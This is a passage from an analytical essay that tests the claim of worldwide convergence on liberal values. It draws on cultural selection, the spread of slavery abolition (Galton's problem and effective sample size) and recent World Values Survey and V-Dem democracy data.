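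Evidence that particular values helped or harmed a society's survival is scarce. Richerson and colleagues admit that the New Guinea reports contain little about which customs helped clans to win. They find a better example in the cattle-keeping Nuer and Dinka of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives the bride's, bound more people into each tribe, so the Nuer could field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many Dinka lineages. These customs clearly affected survival, but they concerned cattle and marriage rather than how much strangers matter.

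Conquest could have pushed the world's values in either direction. The Moriori and the foragers suggest that it removed gentle societies. If so, changes of mind have had to offset that loss, and moral progress within the surviving societies was greater than the record suggests. But cruel societies make enemies who may destroy them. The Assyrian empire, whose kings boasted of torture, fell to an alliance of Babylonians and Medes at the end of the seventh century BC. Many of the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects joined the Spanish against them. The Confederacy lasted four years and Nazi Germany twelve. This list may be selective, because modern readers remember these defeats with satisfaction.

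Inclusion may also help a society to last. In about 215 BC, King Philip V of Macedon wrote to the city of Larissa, urging it to admit more citizens. He observed that the Romans gave citizenship even to slaves they had freed, and that this had made them strong enough to found colonies in many places. Rome later conquered Macedon. If societies that admit outsiders field bigger armies and suffer fewer revolts, selection will produce a real widening of the moral circle, whether or not inclusion is right. The Roman case is mixed, though, because Rome also enslaved people on a vast scale.

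Some researchers doubt that selection can act on societies. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* sets out the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many neighbours as well as from their parents, so a custom has no clear line of descent. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca (2016)* draws on fieldwork in two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side, and this fieldwork also counts against treating the cultural group as the unit of evolution. If these critics are right, values often outlive the societies that held them. After Rome conquered Greece, for example, educated Romans went on reading Greek philosophers. A careful investigator would therefore ask whether each lost society's people died, moved or were absorbed, and which of their values the winners took over.

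### The freedoms that Graeber and Wengrow think people lost

*The Dawn of Everything*, by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow (2021), makes the fullest recent case that people have lost something valuable. They argue that people in many earlier societies had three freedoms that hardly anyone has now: to move away and expect a welcome elsewhere, to ignore orders, and to rearrange their society. In parts of North America, travellers could find hosts from their own clan hundreds of miles from home, among people who spoke another language. Some peoples of the Great Plains gave a police force power to punish during the bison hunt, then took that power away when the season ended.

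The Wendat, whom the French called the Huron, are one of their main examples. Wendat chiefs could persuade but not command, and French missionaries complained that nobody had to obey anybody. These complaints are fairly good evidence because the missionaries disapproved of what they described and had no wish to make it attractive. Huemer's definition of liberalism includes opposition to gratuitous coercion, and he has argued elsewhere that governments have no special right to obedience, so he in particular should count the end of such societies as a loss.

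Graeber and Wengrow reject Boehm's history. They praise his account of how foragers keep would-be bullies down, but object that he assumes everyone chose to live this way for some 200,000 years. They take Ice Age graves such as those at Sunghir in Russia, where mourners buried a few people with thousands of ivory beads, as a sign that hierarchy came and went long before farming. Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, grew up around 1050 and was empty by about 1400, and they think later peoples of the region deliberately rejected that kind of rule. In their view, people have gained and lost freedom many times, not in a single U-shaped curve, which makes the choice of starting date matter even more.

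Several reviewers found the evidence in *The Dawn of Everything* weaker than Graeber and Wengrow implied. The book relies heavily on a dialogue that the French baron Lahontan published in 1703, in which a Wendat thinker criticises European society. The historian David Bell objected that such dialogues were a European literary form and that Lahontan may have been voicing his own opinions. Graeber and Wengrow answer that the speaker was modelled on a real statesman, Kandiaronk, whom other Europeans also described as a brilliant debater. They also write that colonists who had lived among Native Americans usually chose to stay. The historian Daniel Immerwahr checked the dissertation they cite and found that it concluded instead that young children tended to assimilate and older captives did not.

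The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah questioned the book's claim that some early cities managed without kings. Archaeologists have found no palaces at some of these cities, but that is weak evidence that nobody ruled there, just as a blank in a database is weak evidence that nobody feared moralizing gods. The historian Walter Scheidel argued that Graeber and Wengrow pay too little attention to the material pressures, above all farming and population growth, that made some arrangements far more likely to last than others. If Scheidel is right, people may have tried many ways of living, as the book maintains, and still had little control over which ones survived.

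In 1649, after epidemics had killed perhaps half the Wendat, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, broke up the Wendat confederacy and adopted many of the survivors. The Wendat tortured some of their own prisoners of war to death, so this was not a gentle people falling to a cruel one. Chiefs in both societies could not command, so it was not a hierarchical state destroying a free people either. The winners and losers would have scored about the same on freedom from command, and the conquest would therefore have contributed almost nothing to the selection term in Price's equation.

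## Counting how many societies got there independently

A society can escape conquest and still take its values from a stronger neighbour. Huemer argues that liberal values did not spread at random, and one of his reasons is that they reached nearly every country. Agreement among 49 countries to abolish slavery would be remarkable if each had thought it over separately. But if one country abolished it and then argued, bribed or bombarded the others into following, we mainly need to explain that first country's decision.

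Societies that copy or coerce one another are not separate pieces of evidence, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a London meeting with a table of the marriage customs of some 350 peoples and argued that certain customs tended to go together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those peoples had arrived at their customs separately, since some might be copies of a single original. Anyone who counts countries faces the same question.

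### Neckties and parliaments

Scott Alexander's dialogue on Slate Star Codex uses neckties to illustrate the problem. Almost nobody used to wear one, and now important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria do. One speaker says that by Huemer's reasoning, ties are probably the objectively correct fashion. The other replies that ties would be better evidence if a dozen civilisations had arrived at them independently. She agrees and says that the same goes for values. India, for example, had some help from the British example in becoming a democracy with a two-chamber parliament.

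He then offers Japan, Russia and China as countries that liberalised without ever being colonies. She answers that Japan qualifies only if "colony" is defined very narrowly, since the United States occupied it after 1945 and drafted its constitution, and that human rights hardly took hold in the other two. He replies that Mao at least claimed to want freedom, which no Ming emperor would have bothered to do. Forethought similarly observes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic. The pretence is good evidence that democracy has prestige, but prestige also spreads customs with no moral value, such as wearing neckties.

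Unlike neckties, slavery is something people argue about and give reasons for their views on, so the comparison can't show that abolition was a fashion. It shows only that worldwide spread doesn't prove abolition was more than a fashion.

### How causes and countries influenced each other

Huemer's other argument from coincidence is that so many issues moved in the same direction. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that a coincidence needs explaining only if the things that coincide are independent, and these issues were not. Slavery was often a racist practice, so campaigns against slavery and racism were linked. The end of empires helped democracy spread. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown said that the nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights came directly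 out of the campaign against slavery, and that the turn against flogging in the Royal Navy came partly from the turn against whipping on plantations.

Countries also influenced one another through example, negotiation and force. Hopster points to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments negotiated through the United Nations after a war that many of them had just been through. A shared experience like that can lead countries to change in similar ways even if none copies another.

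He concedes that such influences don't explain why the shared direction was liberal. They make the coincidence smaller, but what started the movement still needs an explanation.

### The effective number of cases

The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the cases are linked. Suppose an investigator averages some measurement, such as the date of abolition, over *n* countries, and the measurement has variance σ² in each. If the countries are independent, the average has variance σ²/*n*. Now suppose that every pair of countries has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 if their dates are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. The variance of the sum then contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

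$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

A sample of independent countries would be equally precise if it contained

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

countries. This is the effective number of cases. For the 49 abolition dates, which Huemer took from a Wikipedia timeline, it is 49 ÷ 5.8, or about 8, if *r* is 0.1, and 49 ÷ 25, or about 2, if *r* is 0.5.

| Correlation between countries (*r*) | Effective number from 49 countries | Effective number from 195 countries |
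|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 195 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding countries hardly helps once they are linked, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Eight independent societies would hardly ever all drift the same way by chance, but two would do so half the time. The effective number is exact for averages but only a rough guide to the chance of such agreement. The formula also applies to issues. Huemer's summary lists nine, from war to colonisation, and if they are correlated at 0.5, they count as 1.8 independent issues.

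All these values of *r* are assumptions. An investigator could estimate the real one by grouping countries by coloniser or by the anti-slavery treaties they signed, then comparing the spread of abolition dates within groups with the overall spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dates have a standard deviation of 40 years overall and 28 years within groups. Differences within groups then make up 28² ÷ 40², or 49 per cent, of the variance. The other 51 per cent lies between groups, so the dates of two countries in the same group have a correlation of about 0.5. Dates in different groups may also be correlated, especially if one power signed treaties with all the countries.

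Dates alone can mislead, because a government that resisted foreign pressure for a century and then gave in has a late date but did not decide independently. Colonies need separate treatment. Suppose one act of parliament freed the slaves in 20 of the 49 countries and the other 29 each decided independently. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.16, which gives an effective number of about 6, although there were 30 decisions. The estimate is too low because a simple average counts that one parliament 20 times. Merging countries that shared a decision before applying the formula corrects this.

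### British pressure and colonial rule

Abolition is a good test case because its spread left many records. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain worked to end other countries' slave trades. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil outlawed the trade within months. In 1851 the Royal Navy bombarded Lagos and replaced its king with a rival who had agreed to stop selling slaves.

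The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, cites an estimate that the effort cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year from 1807 to 1867. *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), a paper from History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's historical record, says that the campaign at one point occupied more than 13 per cent of the Navy's manpower. The cost suggests that British governments meant what they said, but it also shows how hard they pushed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, another interview, Brown says that no country abolished slavery "independent of the example or the force of the British Empire". He thinks that without British pressure there would probably have been no domestic movement against the slave trade in Portugal, France or the Netherlands.

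Colonial rule reduces the count further. The British act of 1833 covered what are now Jamaica, Barbados, Guyana, Mauritius and South Africa, among others, so a chart that gives each of them a point counts one vote in Parliament several times. According to *Eighty-Eight Years*, a review in Reviews in History of a book on American slavery, European governments imposed abolition on their Caribbean colonies, with the important exception of Haiti. But people in the colonies did influence the 1833 vote, as a great slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the empire.

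Foreign pressure to end the slave trade also did not always extend to ending slavery. Brazil kept slavery for 38 years after it outlawed the trade, and Brazilian campaigners and slaves who walked off the plantations played a large part in abolishing it. Reviews in History attributes the late abolitions in Brazil, Cuba, Puerto Rico and the American South to a mixture of revolutionary movements and outside pressure. Cases like these are partly independent, so it would be equally wrong to score them as 0 or as 1.

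### Candidates for independent cases

Haiti is the clearest exception to Brown's rule. The rebels of 1791 were not following Britain, which was then the leading slave-trading nation. British troops invaded the colony in 1793 and spent five years trying to conquer it and preserve slavery there. The French government abolished slavery throughout its colonies in 1794, largely because of the revolt. Napoleon reversed this eight years later, but the Haitians defeated his army, and their constitution of 1805 abolished slavery for ever. In 1816 Haiti's president gave Simón Bolívar ships and weapons in return for a promise to free the slaves of Spanish America. The Haitians had heard the French revolutionaries' talk of rights, so they were not isolated from Europe, but they knew slavery was bad without Europeans telling them.

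Some northern American states also acted before Britain. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery, and Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the British campaign formed its national committee. But Quakers in Philadelphia and London had been exchanging letters and pamphlets about slavery for years, so the two movements are best treated as one.

China restricted slavery much earlier. In AD 9 the emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves, complaining that the markets penned people up like cattle and horses. He cannot have got the idea from Europe. But owners kept the slaves they had, and he withdrew the ban three years later. MacAskill notes that later Chinese rulers also tried to limit slavery, often as a move in a power struggle, and that slavery kept returning with new dynasties. China finally abolished it in 1909 as part of a legal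 reform based on foreign models. The government hoped the reform would persuade foreign powers to give up their own courts in China.

In 1587 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi objected to the Portuguese shipping Japanese people abroad as slaves, and soon afterwards he banned the trade in people generally. His armies then invaded Korea and brought back tens of thousands of captives, many of whom ended up as slaves. The ban seems to have protected Japanese people more than it condemned slavery. Long labour contracts that amounted to sale, especially of girls to brothels, continued until 1872. The government moved against them that year after it was embarrassed by an international dispute over Chinese labourers on a Peruvian ship.

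| Case | What changed | Independent of the British campaign? | Rejected slavery in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, AD 9 | Ban on slave sales, withdrawn in AD 12 | Yes | No |
| Spain, 1542 | Ban on enslaving Native Americans | Yes | No, Africans remained slaves |
| Japan, about 1590 | Ban on buying and selling people | Yes | No |
| Russia, 1723 | Household slaves became taxable serfs | Yes | No |
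| Pennsylvania, 1780 | Gradual emancipation | Partly | Largely |
| Haiti, 1793–1805 | Revolt, then a constitutional ban | Yes | Yes |
| China, 1909 | Abolition | No | Yes |

By this count, large societies have independently rejected slavery as such about twice, once in the English-speaking Atlantic world and once in Haiti. Both rejections came within the same few decades, in places linked by the same shipping. Peoples who left no records may also have rejected it. Graeber and Wengrow argue that some peoples of northern California knew about their northern neighbours' slaveholding and refused to imitate it, though the evidence for their motives is thin.

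Unease about slavery has many more independent sources than abolition does. Brown says that almost every moral or religious tradition has described slavery as in some way "against nature", and the elaborate defences of it suggest that someone was raising doubts. This unease supports Huemer better than the dates of abolition do. But one would also expect it in a world where anyone could be captured and enslaved, and for thousands of years it led to very little abolition.

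### Whether abolition had to happen

With so few independent cases, historians can't easily tell whether abolition was likely or a matter of luck. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher attacked this idea in 1977 with extensive trade statistics. Most specialists now agree that the slave trade was still flourishing when Parliament banned it.

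In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill concludes that abolition may well have been contingent, meaning it could quite easily have gone otherwise. He asks whether it resembles electricity, which people were more or less bound to adopt once they had the idea, or the necktie, which might never have caught on. He relies heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), which tries to explain why a movement formed in Britain in the late 1780s and not before. Many Britons already thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it. The American Revolution made the subject political, because each side blamed the other for slavery. If the Americans had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger, and Parliament more anxious not to provoke it. Even after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, the end of slavery itself was far from certain. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, a leading campaigner,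 would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He adds that Brown emphasises the unusual moment, and MacAskill the activists' choices. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he declines to call today's consensus against slavery unlikely. The two statements are compatible if the hard part was starting a movement, and Brown thinks that once one existed, it was far more likely to win.

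Several critics think this gives too much credit to a few campaigners. Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill singles out the Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. He also says MacAskill neglects earlier opponents of slavery and the many cultures that did without it. If opposition had that many sources, its success depended less on any one of them. But Louverture and Lincoln led wars that either side might have won, so their examples are a poor argument that slavery's end was inevitable.

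History News Network says Western opinion turned suddenly against slavery around 1750, a generation before the British campaign. This suggests a broader cause than one committee in London. The historian David Eltis argues that the growth of liberal thought made abolition very likely. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the abolitionists made slavery end sooner but wonders whether, if they had failed, other activists would have taken up the cause.

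MacAskill says that independent antislavery movements would be strong evidence for Eltis's view. He finds early signs of one in France, but Jacques Pierre Brissot, who founded the main French society, was inspired by a visit to the campaigners in London. The lack of a clearly independent movement is weaker evidence for contingency than it looks, because a movement that spreads quickly leaves other societies little time to start their own. If ten other societies each had a 10 per cent chance per decade of producing a movement, and the British one reached them all after ten years, the chance that none would have started its own by then is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If the British had never begun, the chance that at least one of the ten would have done so within fifty years is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The long absence of such movements before 1750 is better evidence for Brown's view,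 unless something new had made them possible by then.

### Imposition, imitation and persuasion

A group may have adopted a borrowed value because a stronger party made the consequences of refusing too severe. The Mormon Church had treated polygamy as a religious principle for decades when the American government set out to stop it. An 1887 act dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize its property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that God had shown him the practice must end. Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so submission eventually became belief. A survey of Mormons today would find sincere disapproval but wouldn't reveal that it began with government pressure.

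Imitation is copying something because admired or successful people do it, without weighing the reasons for it. North Korea calls itself a democratic people's republic and holds elections that offer voters one approved candidate. No foreign army forced it to keep holding them. Its rulers copied the form of democracy because it confers respectability, but left out the competition that might have removed them from power.

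The Quakers are the best example of persuasion. In Brown's account, they owned slaves from the time they first settled in the Americas. But they had no fixed doctrine and gave dissenters more of a hearing than most churches did, so members who thought slaveholding incompatible with Quaker hostility to violence could argue their case for years. These members gradually won, and Quakers gave up valuable property that the law entitled them to keep. Brown stresses that part of the appeal was being visibly different from other people. By 1776 the persuaded majority in Philadelphia was also imposing its view on the rest by expelling members who refused to free their slaves.

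Most real cases are mixtures like this one, and it makes sense to record them as mixtures. All three count as borrowed in a tally of independent cases, but they differ as evidence about the value, because only persuasion depends much on the value's merits.

### The comparison with science

A realist like Huemer, who believes in objective moral truths, can accept nearly all of this. Scientific theories also spread by contact. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* he observes that astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela agree about the age of the Earth, although their ancestors told different stories about it. Societies converge on such theories once they encounter them and the evidence for them. Most people who believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, Huemer included, have never examined that evidence and trust their culture's experts. He argues that they still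 know the Earth's age, because the experts used a reliable method. He thinks people can likewise know that slavery is wrong by inheriting the belief from reformers who saw more clearly than their contemporaries.

The reply shows that a borrowed belief need not be a bad one, but it does not restore the 49 cases as independent evidence. The evidence for the age of the Earth comes from measurements of rocks and meteorites that different laboratories have repeated, not from the number of countries that accept it. If the case for abolition is similar, its evidence lies in how the first abolitionists reached their view and whether others could check it, and the number of countries that followed adds little.

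Britain also used its Navy to suppress the slave trade, but never to enforce a scientific finding such as the age of the Earth. Conquest has spread both Christianity and Islam over large parts of the world, and they contradict each other on important points, so the spread of a belief by conquest is not reliable evidence that it is true. The comparison with science therefore works better for the Quakers, who came to oppose slavery through persuasion, than for the king of Lagos, who agreed to end the slave trade under British naval pressure.

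We can test whether people adopted a borrowed value because the arguments for it persuaded them by looking at what they did when the pressure eased. France's abolition of slavery in 1794 fails this test, because Napoleon restored slavery as soon as he thought he could. The Mormon rejection of polygamy does better, because the main Church still expels members who practise it, even though Utah reduced the penalty for polygamy between consenting adults to little more than a fine in 2020. It is encouraging that former colonies did not make slavery legal again after independence, but any that tried would have faced penalties under treaties and condemnation from abroad.

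Willingness to bear a cost is informative too. Brown told 80,000 Hours that signing an antislavery petition in Britain cost people almost nothing, since the slaves were overseas. Quakers who freed their own slaves gave better evidence of conviction. (Whether such people had the better of the argument, as the philosopher Bernard Williams would ask, is a separate matter.)

People show most clearly that they understand a borrowed value when they apply it where those they borrowed it from do not want it applied. Someone who merely copies a value will copy its exceptions too. Haitian rebels claimed the rights of man against French planters, and Indian nationalists quoted British principles of self-government against British rule. Both groups understood the reasons for these values well enough to see that the exceptions did not follow from them.

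## Testing the trend on data gathered as events happened

Most of the corrections so far have involved guessing about societies whose people we can no longer interview. We have better evidence for the last few decades. Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have returned to many of the same countries every few years and asked a new sample of adults the same questions. Each year, other researchers rate how democratic nearly every country is.

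The main advantage of survey data is that interviewers record a country's values before anyone knows whether those values will spread, and the answers stay on file even if the values later disappear. In this respect, a survey wave is like Wald's count of the bombers that set out. Respondents also speak for themselves, so nobody has to infer what a farmer thought from what his landlord wrote.

Some selection remains. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA, 2025) reports that the World Values Survey and its European sister study have covered more than 120 countries and societies, home to 92 per cent of the world's people. But measuring change requires surveying a country at least twice, and only 76 countries in the World Values Survey data up to 2022 had been surveyed that often. People in police states may also give whatever answer seems safe.

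Surveys also cover only a selection of moral questions. Western researchers designed the first surveys and asked about matters in dispute at home, such as divorce and homosexuality. Confucian scholars might have asked more about duties to ancestors. Pollsters rarely ask about settled matters, such as whether slavery is justifiable, so surveys probably make the world look more divided than it is, which is a point in Huemer's favour. The wording of questions can also change. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* reports a critic's claim that some apparent changes in values partly reflect new translations of the questions.

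### How Jackson and Medvedev measured divergence

The behavioural scientists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey to find out whether the world's values were converging. They analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 national cultures gave between 1981 and 2022. Of the 1,011 items in the combined data, they kept 40 that concerned values and had appeared in all seven waves. (So the questions had to survive as well.)

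They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers within each country. For each question in each wave, they calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which rises as countries diverge. As a second measure, they took each country's distance from the world median on each question.

Both measures rose. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, though the average increase was only 0.004 per wave, or about 0.024 over the whole period. A few questions changed far more. Between the first wave and the last, the spread grew by 141 per cent on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions that diverged most were about divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven relate strongly to what the political scientist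 Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour the individual's freedom from the group.

Part of this divergence could come from the survey adding countries. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the last, and a more varied list of countries will look more divided even if nobody changes their mind. So they repeated the test on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The divergence therefore seems real, but it has slowed, and I would put less weight on percentages that start from the small first wave. The result also held when they accounted for neighbouring countries resembling each other (Galton's problem).

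### Growing apart while moving the same way

Countries can grow less alike even while moving in the same direction. Jackson and Medvedev's examples include this kind of divergence as well as countries moving in opposite directions.

| Question | Western country | Asian country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
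| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia, 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Is obedience important in children? (share saying yes) | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |

In the first two rows, both places became more permissive, but the Western country moved faster, so the gap widened. In the last row, they moved in opposite directions. Values diverged in all three rows, but only the last contradicts a worldwide trend toward liberalism.

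The continental averages fit less well with Huemer's claim that the trend affects "virtually every country on Earth". On the seven most divergent questions, Europe, Oceania and both Americas became steadily more liberal, while Asia and Africa changed little. The economist Robin Hanson concludes in *World Value Drift*, published on Overcoming Bias, that the rest of the world isn't following the rich West. He adds that elites elsewhere are probably much closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow their elites eventually.

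Countries have meanwhile grown more like their neighbours. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the seven waves, from 0.16 to 0.35, and countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) reports a related pattern in Europe between 1990 and 2014, where values diverged along a new geopolitical line after the fall of communism. If reason alone were drawing people toward the same values, geography should matter less over time. Regional convergence looks more like neighbours influencing one another.

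Newer polls suggest that moral views in Africa and Asia are less static than they appeared. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys in 25 countries, 22 of which the Pew Research Center had also polled in 2013. In half of those 22, fewer people now call divorce morally wrong. The share fell most in Kenya, from 59 to 30 per cent. It fell from 61 to 55 per cent in Nigeria but rose in India. Western views don't always become more liberal either. A Gallup poll reported in Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026) found that Americans had become less accepting of birth control and of having children outside marriage within a year, though a single year's change in one country means little.

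Huemer has a reasonable reply, because he expected convergence over centuries or millennia, and values that spread from leaders to followers will diverge before they converge. Suppose approval of something rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 80 years in one country, and a second country makes the same change at the same speed 40 years later. The gap grows from nothing to 0.4 in the first 40 years, stays there for the next 40, and closes in the last 40. Jackson and Medvedev found a gap that grew and then levelled off, which would fit the first 80 years of this example. It would fit equally well if the West had moved to a new position and stopped, and nobody had followed.

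### The prediction that wealth brings self-expression

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who directed the World Values Survey for many years, gave a reason to expect other countries to follow the West. He argued that people who grow up worrying about survival come to value security and obedience, while people who grow up safe and prosperous care more about self-expression and personal choice. As secure generations replace insecure ones, a country's values should change. Welzel extended the theory to say that valuing self-expression and personal choice creates demand for democracy. Democracy Digest relays a claim from this school that support for emancipative values has been "rising across the globe". That can be true of the world average even if most of the change happened in the West.

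Jackson and Medvedev's results support part of the prediction. Rich countries tended to have similar values, and Japan's ended up fairly close to those of Germany and New Zealand. But although income per head rose similarly in Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, approval of homosexuality rose by 0.25 in Canada and only 0.15 in Hong Kong. Wealth was associated with distinctive values in Europe, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link in Asia or Africa.

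That last result is weaker evidence against Inglehart than it looks, because their measure of distinctiveness is distance from the world median. Suppose the median on some question is 0.40. A country that grows rich and moves from 0.29 to 0.44 has become more liberal, as Inglehart would expect, but its distance from the median has fallen from 0.11 to 0.04. A fair test would use the level of each country's values as well as its distance from everyone else's. (Whether wealth causes the change at all is a further question.)

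### Democracy since 2016

Huemer also made a claim that later events could test. He wrote in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that democracy had reached about half of all countries and "appears poised to take over the globe". Polity, the dataset he used, currently stops in 2018, but V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, provides a similar check. It combines ratings from thousands of experts and counts a country as a democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and adequate voting rights and freedom of speech and association.

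On that definition, the number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016, the year Huemer's article appeared. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Because some countries are close to the line between the two, the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Democracies make up 49 per cent of the countries counted, so Huemer's "about half" is still right, but democracy has not spread further since his article appeared.

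The trend has reversed since 2005, when 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so. In 2025, 18 were becoming more democratic and 44 less so. A country is counted only if its score changes by a total of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other organisations agree that democracy has declined. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports a twentieth consecutive year of falling global freedom. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) describes stagnation, along with declines in the credibility of elections, press freedom and access to justice. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) compares several indices and finds a decline in each. These findings are not fully independent, because experts who rate the same countries read much of the same news and may all have become gloomier.

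V-Dem's figures also depend more on hindsight than they seem to. The project recalculates its entire dataset every year, back to 1789, and may discover only later that a country had begun to decline. This probably makes the scores more accurate, but it means that later knowledge can change the scores for earlier years. A careful investigator would keep the old releases and compare what the experts wrote at the time.

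The decline is strong evidence against Huemer's forecast about democracy but weaker evidence against his claim about values, because even accurate scores measure what governments do rather than what citizens believe.

### Counting countries or counting people

How serious the decline looks depends on what one averages over. Nord and colleagues calculate the world's average score for liberal democracy in four ways. The score includes elections, the rule of law and limits on the executive.

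| Weighted by | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | 2025 level last seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Territory | Not given | Not given | 1989 |
| Economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | None of the past 50 years |

Measured by population, democracy had been declining for more than a decade when Huemer's article appeared. The share of people living in democracies fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to 26 per cent in 2025. About 41 per cent of people now live in countries that are becoming less democratic, and 5 per cent live in countries that are becoming more democratic.

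India accounts for much of this. It has 1.4 billion people, about 17 per cent of the world's population. V-Dem's data now class it as an autocracy, while another dataset, the Lexical Index, still classes it as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would raise the share of people living in democracies from 26 per cent to well over 40. But as Our World in Data points out, every index it checked shows some democratic decline in India, and across the indices the global decline tends to be larger when measured by population than by number of countries.

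An average over people also depends on fewer cases than it seems to. If each country has a share *w* of the world's population, the average is about as precise as one over

$$\frac{1}{\sum w^2}$$

countries of equal size. With present populations this comes to about 14, even if every country moves independently, because India and China make up a third of the total.

Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population, because democracy means rule by the people and small countries' gains don't make up for large countries' losses. This makes sense for judging how free people are. But Huemer's argument was about how many societies had come to accept democracy, so India and the Seychelles each count once. Either choice is defensible if the investigator makes it before looking at the results.

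### What two decades can show about a trend of centuries

A slow upward trend will often include decades of decline. On V-Dem's scale the average country went from close to zero two centuries ago to about 0.4, a gain of roughly 0.02 per decade. Suppose that this is the true trend, and that each decade also brings a random shock, up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure). After *n* decades the expected gain is 0.02*n* and the standard deviation is 0.04√*n*, so the chance that the score is lower than at the start is

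$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.02\,n}{0.04\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\left(-0.5\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. This comes to 31 per cent for one decade, 24 per cent for two and about 1 per cent for twenty. With no trend at all, the chance is always 50 per cent. A fall over two decades is therefore about twice as probable without a trend as with one. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 2 should shift a person's opinion only a little. The calculation also assumes that the investigator chose the starting date in advance, since any series that isn't at its highest point today has fallen from its peak.

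Earlier reversals also suggest caution, since democracy declined in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, and both times recovered to new heights. Nord and colleagues cite research by their colleague Staffan Lindberg in which he calls the present wave worse than the 1930s, while Our World in Data says that the global average fell much further then. The two mostly measure different things. Democracy is now declining in more countries at once, but in the 1930s more than half of the world's democracies broke down. According to Re: Russia, Lindberg also says the present wave is slower and usually less violent.

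Huemer can't dismiss the last two decades altogether, though. He supported his forecast by observing that democracy had spread to as many countries in about twenty years as in the previous two hundred. By the same reasoning, the poor years since then count against the forecast.

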